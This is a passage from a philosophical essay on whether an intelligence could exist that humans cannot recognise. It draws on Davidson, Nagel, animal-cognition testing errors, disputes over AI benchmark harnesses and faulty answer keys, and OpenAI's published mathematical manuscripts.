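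The five steps also concern only what we could have grounds for. To rule out an untranslatable language, Davidson needs the further premise that nothing is a language if we could never have grounds for calling it one. He thought it unsatisfactory simply to assert this, so he offered an argument about truth instead. He doubts that we understand "true" when someone describes an alien way of thinking as "largely true but not translatable". Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he holds that a theory of truth for German must state when each German sentence is true, for example that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The last three words translate the German sentence, and for an untranslatable language we would have no translation to put there.

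This shows that we couldn't say what would make an alien's statements true, but it doesn't obviously show that they aren't true. Before Linear B was deciphered in 1952, nobody could say what would make the sentences on a Linear B tablet true, but a tablet's record of thirty sheep was still either accurate or inaccurate.

Davidson argues that if we can't make sense of two conceptual schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either. He therefore does not conclude that all thinkers share a single way of thinking.

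### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, identifies Nagel's target as the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. "Possibly" includes what we could learn to conceive, so it covers a person who has never seen snow and may be unable to think about snow falling, but could learn to. "We" are people whose minds are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's, so something doesn't count as conceivable if one of us could grasp it only after a huge improvement in her mental powers.

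Nagel asks us to consider people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. A good deal of mathematics is true even though nobody could ever teach it to them. There might also be beings as far above us as we are above those people, and they could say that some truths are beyond us. Nagel thinks this would still be true if those beings had never existed. He finds it "crazily self-important" to suppose that our capacity for thought limits what the universe contains.

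Edward thinks this explains why Nagel's view is attractive but doesn't refute Davidson, who had a reason for departing from it. Nagel never discusses the argument from Tarski. Edward compares Nagel to someone who argues against determinism by explaining why believing in free will feels natural.

Edward offers a different example, in which a child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players show her on the board how the winner could force checkmate in four moves, but she can't follow. Tests show that she will only ever be able to follow such explanations when the position is simple. She has the concepts she needs, since she knows what a king, a move and a checkmate are. So a statement in someone's own language can still be beyond her. A superior being's statements might all have English translations that no English speaker could understand. Davidson can accept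 this, so Edward thinks Nagel was wrong to accuse Davidson of limiting the world to what we can conceive.

Both examples concern truths that some people can't understand, but failing to understand a truth is different from failing to recognise intelligence. The nine-year-olds can tell that ordinary adults are clever because the adults keep solving problems that the children can't. But suppose that all the children ever saw some adults do was write proofs in a notation of their own. The children could watch for years without being able to tell the proofs from scribble. They would have no grounds for calling these adults intelligent, even though the adults were. It would be surprising if there could never be an intelligence that humans were similarly unable to recognise.

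### From lack of grounds to lack of intelligence

Nagel could accept most of what Davidson says about interpretation. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson concludes that no one could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. Nagel can agree but deny that this rules out such others. The dispute is over whether a lack of grounds for attributing intelligence, or thought, to something implies that it has none. Thomas, discussing Nagel's later work, describes him as refusing to draw any principled connection between what we can know and what is real.

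The best reason to tie intelligence to what can be recognised is that "intelligent" might otherwise mean very little. If a thing could be intelligent when no evidence could ever show it, we would seem to have no reason to deny that a stone is intelligent. This worry is pressing for anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on how suitable judges respond. But we have ordinary reasons to deny it. Gravity and friction explain what a stone does, and nothing we know about its insides suggests that it keeps a record of anything or works anything out. Someone who accepts that there could be unrecognisable intelligence can still rule out stones on this evidence.

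Someone who believes in intelligence that humans cannot recognise can't give an example of it. To describe a case, she would have to tell us that the thing is intelligent, which would give us the grounds for recognising it that we were supposed to lack. Because we are not nine, we can describe adults whose intelligence nine-year-olds couldn't recognise. We could never confirm that some intelligence is unrecognisable to us, though it might still be true.

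Wittgenstein writes in *Philosophical Investigations* that "if a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He assumes that the lion is talking, so the remark doesn't directly support the claim that there could be intelligence humans cannot recognise. Just before it, he describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a strange country but still can't understand its people. In both cases, the obstacle seems to be a way of life that the listener doesn't share. Davidson would ask why we should call the lion's noises talk if we couldn't interpret any of them.

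### Novel and learnable to whom

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind express mathematically the idea that a system can make sense to one observer and not to another. They call a system *open-ended* if it never stops making discoveries, which they think any superhuman intelligence must do. Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, who watches what it produces and tries to predict what comes next.

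Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products, and let E stand for the average over any chance in the process. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Learnability: for every *T* and all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

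Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning now, something even harder to predict would always come later. Learnability means that seeing more of the earlier products always makes a given later one easier to predict.

A television that shows only static soon stops being novel, because once a viewer has learned that every dot is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than the present one. If someone keeps switching the television to a random channel, it may go on surprising her, but it isn't learnable, because past channels don't help her predict the next. Hughes and colleagues also imagine a system that designs aircraft. Its designs are new to both a mouse and a student of aerospace engineering, but only the student can learn from them. A superintelligent alien could understand the designs easily but would find nothing new in them.

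The same products can therefore be open-ended for one observer and noise for another. Suppose that the compressors, the invented group of programs that rate one another by short programs, write their messages in a cipher. Underneath, the messages form a course in mathematics that gets steadily harder. Each message is 1,000 bits long, and an observer tries to guess every bit in advance. A member of the group has the key, and a human grader doesn't. Over the first fifty messages, their average numbers of wrong guesses might include these:

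| Observer | Message 30, after seeing 10 | Message 30, after seeing 20 | Message 40, after seeing 10 | Message 40, after seeing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member with the key | 250 | 200 | 350 | 300 |
| Grader without it | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The member finds message 40 harder to predict than message 30, and ten more lessons make both easier, so for the member the messages are novel and learnable. The grader predicts each bit no better than chance, so the messages look like random noise to her. Her error rate doesn't rise with later messages or fall with more lessons, so for her they are neither novel nor learnable.

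Hughes and colleagues think that an average Go player can learn from the play of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, early in the program's training. They think its style later becomes so strange that she can't work out how to use it.

Open-endedness is not the same as intelligence. Hughes and colleagues count biological evolution as open-ended, and few people would call evolution intelligent. They also deny that a language model trained on fixed data is open-ended for anyone who can model those data, though it might still be intelligent. Their definition still lets us state exactly how a system could keep producing what it recognises as discoveries but every human sees as noise. They allow a system to be its own observer, and expect that a superhuman intelligence with a better memory than ours might find itself open-ended after people no longer did. Nagel's superior beings would be in the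 same position.

Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. They might, if being reasonable means making predictions that come to resemble those of *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method that considers every computable explanation and gives more weight to simpler ones. An observer who followed it would eventually crack the compressors' cipher, because a short program containing the cipher and the key explains the messages far better than chance does. But no computer can run the method in full, so agreement among ideal observers may not help actual ones.

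### A program under encryption

The compressors' grader might still be given the key. A harder case is a program that does all its reasoning in encrypted form. Fully homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Whoever runs the calculation sees numbers that look random, and the answer is encrypted too. Suppose that engineers take a program that is good at finding proofs, encrypt it together with its data, leave it running on problems that it generates itself, and destroy the key. The computer repeats the same cycle of operations whatever problem the program is working on, so its activity doesn't reveal what the program is doing.

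Suppose engineers watch a program prove theorems and then encrypt it, so that they can no longer interpret anything it does. They still have excellent grounds for calling it intelligent because of what they saw earlier, so such grounds don't have to come from interpreting what the program does now. If the engineers then die and a fire destroys their records, nobody has any grounds left. But nothing in the computer has changed, and it would be very odd to say that the fire made the program less intelligent. This seems a good reason to think that something can be intelligent even when nobody has grounds for saying so.

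Davidson can reply that the program's reasoning is still interpretable, since the right key would reveal it. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. In practice, then, humans could not recognise the program even with every computer on earth. It is still recognisable in principle, because someone might guess the key at the first attempt and would know it was right when the noise turned into proofs.

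The key has to be much shorter than the record it decodes. If it is just as long, then for any text of the right length there is some key that turns the record into that text. Even a stone would pass the test if long keys were allowed, since one could turn measurements of its vibrations into *Hamlet*, but all the sense would come from the key. Hughes and colleagues need a similar safeguard. Their observer has to decide how to score predictions before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise she could discard the system's output, invent something more interesting and call the system open-ended.

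### A slow intelligence

An intelligence might also escape notice because it is slow. A BLDGBLOG post about strange minds quotes William Burroughs's fictional image of something mineral, near absolute zero, that thinks "in slow formations of crystal". For a more testable case, suppose that something in a river valley keeps a lake at the same level by acting once every sixty years. One time it blocks a stream, and another time it opens an underground channel.

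Someone who lives beside the lake will see it act once or twice and will probably attribute this to geology. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by giving each observer a *time horizon*, the period over which she can watch. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated world and stops surprising people after about a month of training. A human observer's horizon is too short for the lake, because each of their two conditions involves at least three products, and the lake's first and third would be 120 years apart.

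An archive kept for 3,000 years would cover about fifty actions, and it would help only people who could hold enough of it in mind. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading through Wikipedia who has forgotten what a derivative is by the time she reaches the chain rule. A usable archive might show that the lake had returned to the same level by a different means each time, as William James's definition of intelligence requires.

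A sceptic could still point out that ordinary lakes regulate themselves, since a lake drains faster when its water is higher. Better evidence would come from giving the thing a problem it had never met, perhaps by draining the lake with pumps, and waiting sixty years to see its response. If it acted only once in ten million years, archives would be useless, but people who understood its structure well enough could simulate a thousand of its actions on a computer in an afternoon. An intelligence could therefore be too slow for unaided individuals, and perhaps any human institution, to recognise by observation, yet still be recognisable in principle.

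### Shanahan's space of possible minds

In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman invited scholars to describe "the space of possible minds". In *Conscious exotica* (RealClearBooks, 2020), Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, includes in this space chimpanzees, crows, octopuses, whatever has evolved on other planets, and artificial intelligence. He places these minds on two separate scales. One measures how closely their behaviour resembles a human's, and the other concerns consciousness.

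Shanahan adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition does not require likeness to humans, so one thing can be more humanlike than another but less intelligent. ELIZA's conversation was more humanlike than anything a crow does, but a crow can achieve far more of its goals in far more environments. A low position on Shanahan's scale of human-likeness is therefore no evidence that a thing lacks intelligence.

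Intelligence is harder to find in something very unlike us, because we may not know what it is trying to do. We can tell whether a rat succeeds because we know that it wants food. We attribute goals by interpretation, which requires us to assume that the thing mostly acts sensibly in pursuit of its goal, just as Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly right. Suppose that explorers find a machine that has spent ten years moving grains of sand. It is either failing at everything or doing something superbly. If the explorers may credit it with any goal they like, it can't fail, and the triviality objection applies again.

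Observers can do better than guess whether a machine has a goal, because a goal should let them predict what the machine will do when they interfere. If they move a grain and the machine puts it back, and it finds another route when they block the first, they have some evidence that its goal is to keep the grain there, even if they never learn why. If the machine ignored everything they did, they would have no such evidence and might leave without knowing whether it was intelligent.

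## Where human judges and tests have been wrong

Psychologists who study animals have an easier job than the explorers, because they usually know what an animal wants. They have still missed abilities animals had and credited them with abilities they lacked.

### Gibbons, elephants and a horse

In a common test of problem solving, an experimenter puts food out of an animal's reach and ties a string to it. Gibbons did worse at this than other apes and came to be seen as rather unintelligent. In *A Study of Problem-Solving by Gibbons* (1967), Benjamin Beck blamed the way the strings lay flat on the floor. A gibbon's long fingers and short thumb suit swinging through trees but make it hard to pick up something thin from a flat surface. When Beck raised the strings to about shoulder height, the gibbons pulled in the food.

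Researchers made a similar mistake with elephants. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's head where the animal can see it only in a mirror. An animal that touches the mark presumably knows that it is looking at itself. Elephants had failed with small mirrors that they couldn't get close to. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (*Self-Recognition in an Asian Elephant*, 2006) gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about 2.5 metres square, and one of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her head. The other two didn't, which is hard to interpret because an animal may recognise itself but have no wish to remove a mark (Millière and Rathkopf, *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, 2024).

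Elephants also seemed unable to use a stick to reach food. But an elephant has to hold a stick with the tip of its trunk, which it also uses to smell and feel for food. *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (Foerder and colleagues, 2011) describes tests with Kandula, a seven-year-old elephant at the National Zoo in Washington. The researchers hung fruit out of his reach and left him sticks, which he never used to get it. After several unsuccessful sessions, he rolled a large plastic cube under the fruit and stood on it.

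The best-known mistake in the other direction involved a horse, Clever Hans. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people show Hans number cards. Hans tapped the correct number 98% of the time when the questioner had seen it, but only 8% of the time when the questioner hadn't. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and unknowingly straightened up at the right tap, and Hans stopped when they did.

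The gibbons' testers had made it hard for the animals to show an ability they had, whereas Hans's questioners had given him the answers themselves. Hans could read movements so small that the commission never saw them, but his admirers missed this unusual ability because they were looking for arithmetic.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists describe these errors by distinguishing *competence*, what a system can do, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. Gibbons performed badly on the string problem despite having the competence to solve it, while Hans performed well without competence in arithmetic.

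Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that comparisons should put people and machines under the same constraints. For example, some vision programs label a patch of static as an armadillo. This doesn't prove that they see differently from people, because the programs had to choose from a list of objects, while a person can say "that's just static". In experiments by Firestone and a colleague, people given the same kind of list picked the program's label more often than expected by chance.

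Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly to language models, often asking whether a good score hides a lack of competence but seldom whether a bad score hides competence. They suspect this comes from a well-meant wish to resist *anthropomorphism*, the habit of crediting machines with human qualities on thin evidence. But resisting that bias can encourage the opposite one, *anthropocentric* bias, of which they describe two forms.

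The first, which they call *auxiliary oversight*, is taking a failure as proof that an ability is missing when something unrelated to the ability caused the failure. They find three kinds of such causes in language models.

Some tests demand a skill beyond the one they are meant to measure. A researcher can test whether a model knows grammar by asking it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or by checking which sentence it assigns a higher probability to. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gives better results. The first also requires the model to comment on grammar, which many fluent speakers find hard.

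Unequal preparation can have the same effect. One team found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better.

A model may also have too little computation available. One experimental model can refine its internal state as many times as its operators allow before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks" after more. Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Researchers trained a small network to do clock arithmetic (where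 9 plus 5 is 2) and found that it had learned a general method but still made mistakes, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered.

The second form of bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. For example, a model might add numbers by a procedure that no schoolchild learns. Millière and Rathkopf say that what matters is whether the procedure works for new numbers. A huge table of memorised sums would not count as competence at addition, and its failure on any sum it doesn't contain is a better reason for rejecting it than its difference from human methods.

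### Explaining away failure

If a critic can blame every failure on something unrelated to the ability being tested, then no result could count against the claim that a model has that ability. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this problem by treating both success and failure as evidence, though further facts can overturn either.

Their own example of an ongoing dispute shows how hard it can be to decide. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people at letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as a sign that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, and that models count badly without a tool such as Python. People have to keep track of positions too,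 but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

For Millière and Rathkopf, whether counting is an obstacle to the ability or part of it depends on what happens inside the system. They treat a failure as unrelated to the ability if it comes from parts that play no role when the system succeeds. This rule is sensible but hard to apply when nobody knows which parts those are. An experimenter can instead remove the suspected obstacle, as Beck did. In their reply, *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Webb and colleagues did this by letting GPT-4 write and run code so that it could count reliably. It then solved the shuffled puzzles about as well as people do, which suggests that counting was the problem.

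Removing an obstacle also carries a risk, because an experimenter who helps may unknowingly give away the answer, as Hans's questioner did. Experimenters can guard against this by checking that the help doesn't contain the answer.

### A harness that forgets

In July 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to work out an unfamiliar game by playing it. The score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had already beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

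Sol reasons privately before it replies. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises older material instead of dropping it. Sol then scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, on the 25 games ARC Prize has published, and produced about a sixth as much text.

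These percentages are not shares of games won. For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize divides a human baseline by the number of moves the system took and squares the result:

level score = (baseline moves ÷ moves taken)²

Scores are capped for systems that beat the baseline, and later levels count for more. Because the ratio of baseline moves to the system's moves is squared, a system that completed every level in three times the baseline number of moves would score only 11%. A low score can therefore mean either that a system is slow or that it can't solve the levels. In one game that OpenAI shows, the leading models were stuck, as none had got past the first level with the official harness.

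The human baseline is also stricter than it sounds. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people at a test centre in San Francisco. A game counts as solvable by humans if at least two players finish it, and in one game only 2 of 14 did. People who never complete a level don't affect its baseline, which is the median result of those who do. Until April 2026 the baseline was the second-best player's result. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48%. Critics who held Sol to a standard of 100% were therefore comparing it with people who had succeeded. Millière and Rathkopf mention the term *anthropofabulation* for the wider habit of judging other minds by an exaggerated picture of our own.

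### The case for a common harness

ARC Prize had reasons for keeping its harness plain. Its paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes harnesses that researchers built with three of the public games in mind and then tried on the rest. One of these harnesses raised the model Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of a game called TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

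The first result shows that the model could read the screen and send its moves, so an inability to see the game had not held it back. But the researchers had supplied the harness with a strategy that suited some games and not others. ARC Prize made the same point more bluntly when it released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players, so that, like Hans, it gets the right answers from people.

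OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain nothing about the games, and any developer can use them for any task. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowing general settings that are "available to all API users". He admitted that different companies would then take the test under different conditions, but thought this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

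In September, when GPT-6 Astra appeared, ARC Prize ran it both ways. The five scores in this dispute answer different questions.

| Score | Model and games | Harness | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | Sol, semi-private games | Standard | How does Sol compare with other companies' models under the same bare conditions? |
| 13.3% | Sol, public games | Standard | How does Sol do on the published games under those conditions? |
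| 38.3% | Sol, public games | OpenAI's two settings | How much better does it do there when it keeps its reasoning? |
| 62.7% | Astra, semi-private games | Standard | How does Astra compare with other models, including Sol, under the bare conditions? |
| 99.9% | Astra, semi-private games | Provider Adapter | How well does Astra play with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it? |

ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private games, but it has to send them to companies' servers during a test. It is unclear whether the public games are easier or harder than these. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. The claim that Sol had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 5 compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones.

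A more popular comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had also printed this comparison without mentioning the difference. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

### Was 7.8% a mistake?

OpenAI thinks Sol played the games below its real ability because it lost its plans after each move and had only the record of the game and a few notes to go by. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with the plain harness, because the model can choose what to write down.

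Their disagreement is partly about what counts as the test-taker. If it is the model alone, a memory for earlier reasoning is outside help, like a pencil. If it is the system that customers use, the official harness removed one of its parts. Millière and Rathkopf's rule doesn't settle this, because we can apply it only if we already know where the system ends.

Astra's results give some support to each side. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% and depended heavily on how much private reasoning it did. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no private reasoning. The standard harness therefore hid much of what Astra could do. Oddly, with that harness Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and only 17.5% with reasoning set to low. This may be because, without private reasoning, it worked things out in its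 visible replies, which the harness kept.

However, Astra scored 62.7% under conditions where Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise, with their own shorthand for objects, positions and plans. Sol's low score therefore did reveal a weakness: it couldn't use its notes as well as Astra. Even with its reasoning kept, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

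I think 7.8% was an accurate score that many people misread. Earlier models' scores may also have been accurate but misread. When GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, ARC Prize attributed part of the failure to models solving a level without learning the game, which left them unable to build on their success. One would expect the same from a player who forgets why her last moves worked. GPT-5.5 might have done badly anyway, but the test as run couldn't distinguish a failure to learn from forgetting.

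By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 97%. However much the harness had lowered scores in July, people who took those low scores as evidence of a lasting limit on this kind of system were wrong.

### Tests that reject correct work

A verifier can also contain mistakes of this kind because, although it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, somebody has to write it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. For each one, a model repairs a piece of software and a computer runs tests on the repair. It is called "Verified" because software developers screened the problems to remove unfair ones.

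The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. It covered 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. For example, a test might look for a function under a name that the problem never mentions, and so reject a working repair that uses another name.

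The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so the benchmark could pass a model that had memorized the published repair, as well as fail one that had repaired the software. If a test requires a name that nobody could have guessed, a model that passes has probably seen the answer before, so failing may be a better sign than passing.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had similar faults. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. If an answer key is wrong, a program that compares answers with it will reject the right answer every time. People value this consistency in automatic checking, but here it would make an error in the key look like a mistake by the models.

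These errors matter most when models are good. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, the errors make little difference to the score of a model that can solve only 5% of the problems, but they may account for most of the failures of a model that can solve nearly all of them. A benchmark can therefore be a reasonable guide for years and then become misleading as models improve, even if nobody changes it.

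### Move 37

Experts can misjudge a machine's work even when it is in full view. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play so early. One of the commentators on the English broadcast thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played there at about 1 in 10,000.

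AlphaGo won the game. One win doesn't prove that any particular move was good, but professionals who studied the game afterwards came to admire this one. Their standard for a good move, that it helps a player win, didn't have to change, but they had misjudged which moves met it.

A strong program's strange move can simply be a mistake. In the fourth game, after Lee played a brilliant move 78, AlphaGo's next moves also looked strange, but they were bad, and Lee won. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 but kept rating its position as favourable until about move 87. For several moves, human observers who thought the program was in trouble judged the position more accurately than it did.

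### Readers who see a label

A reader may judge a text differently just because they believe a machine wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues showed people pairs of texts, including news summaries and persuasive writing, with one text in each pair by a person and the other by a language model. Readers couldn't tell which was which without labels, but when the texts were labelled, they strongly preferred the one marked as human, even when the researchers had secretly swapped the labels.

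The experiment is convincing because the labels were swapped. If readers had preferred only the texts that people wrote, they might have been responding to some quality in the writing. But they preferred the texts labelled as human-written, whoever wrote them, so their preference can't have come from the writing itself.

They weren't necessarily being unreasonable. Someone who reads a news summary usually can't check it against the original article, and in 2024 it was sensible to worry that a language model had made something up, so a label can be useful evidence about what the reader can't see. Marking down an argument because of its author is much harder to defend, since the reader has everything needed to judge whether the conclusion follows. Turing hid the machine from his interrogator for much the same reason, and these results suggest that he was right to.

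### Crediting machines with too much

People also make the opposite mistake, sometimes with very simple programs. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Her request doesn't quite prove that she thought it understood her, since people also like privacy when they write in a diary. But Weizenbaum saw enough similar reactions to be alarmed that using such a simple program so briefly could have this effect.

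More recent experiments have measured this kind of error. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. As with Hans, what impressed the observers had little to do with the ability they thought they were seeing.

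People also generalise too freely from one success to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), collected about 19,000 judgements in which someone saw how a model had answered one question and predicted how it would do on another. We can safely assume that a person who answers a hard physics question can do simple sums, but we can't assume this of language models. When mistakes mattered a great deal, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them with too much. Desmond and Haslam's point about the sea otter, whose use of tools may lead us to assume that it can count, seems to apply here too.

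Those experiments used models from before 2026, and a user who overestimated GPT-4 might judge Astra about correctly. With newer models, though, people could easily still be persuaded by an answer's length, or assume that abilities that go together in humans also go together in machines.

Companies can overrate their own systems too. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for running an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found that five published figures had changed after launch. The rate at which Astra invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Not every change made Astra look better, and another researcher told *Fortune* that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch for innocent reasons. But if a model's results vary by a few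 points from run to run, a company that runs the test ten times and publishes the best result will overstate the model's ability without falsifying anything.

### The errors nobody has found

People discovered each of these errors because they could check the original judgement independently. Beck could move the strings, Pfungst could use a questioner who didn't know the number, and the game of Go had a final result. Without such a check, a mistaken judgement looks just like a correct one, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often people are wrong about machines.

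These cases also don't show which kind of error is more common, because the errors people find depend on where they look. OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it would likely miss tests that accept bad work, since those would be among the problems that models passed.

When two people have searched separately for errors, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many remain. Suppose one proofreader finds 40 mistakes in a book and another finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second has found half of the first one's mistakes, so she has probably found about half of all of them, which suggests a total of 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 are left. But the estimate assumes that they search independently and that every mistake is equally easy to spot. If neither knows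 how to spell "Kolmogorov", both will miss every misspelling of it, and the estimate will not include those mistakes. Human judges of machines have a great deal in common, so there may be abilities that all of them would struggle to notice.

The missed abilities in these cases were all ones that people already cared about: getting food, fixing software and winning at Go. The judges had misapplied a standard they already held, and they used that same standard to correct themselves once they saw the new evidence. If the compressors turned out to be good at something for which people have no word and no test, an adjustment like moving the strings would not help, because nobody would know what to adjust.

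## How a divergence could be detected, and how it could be missed

If every human judge has the same blind spot, collecting more of their opinions will not reveal it. People need ways to check a machine's work even when they cannot follow it. Several such methods exist, but each detects only some divergences.

### Proof checkers

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them in a minute. A proof checker similarly verifies a mathematical proof without having to find it. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the author states a theorem and writes the steps of its proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. It applies the same rules however long the proof is, and nobody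 has to understand the proof for the kernel to check it.

People still have to trust that the kernel has no bug, that the author hasn't slipped in extra axioms, and that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted. The last can be hard to check. For example, Lean's natural numbers are the whole numbers from zero upwards, so 2 − 5 has no ordinary answer among them, and Lean gives it the value 0. As a result, (*a* − *b*) + *b* always equals *a* in school arithmetic, but not for Lean's natural numbers. Someone who doesn't know this may read a correct Lean proof as a proof of something else.

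### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

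Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and people must check the other 216 by reading. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives a slightly different figure from a company representative, who said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Both figures indicate less verification than in August, when OpenAI supplied a Lean proof for every result in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

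Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Reports conflict on who noticed the problems. Fakti.bg says OpenAI found them in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

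Mathematicians have been divided about the rest. Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the citations of other people's work were better in the papers he looked at. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era.

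In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, the model called it "a serious hallucination".

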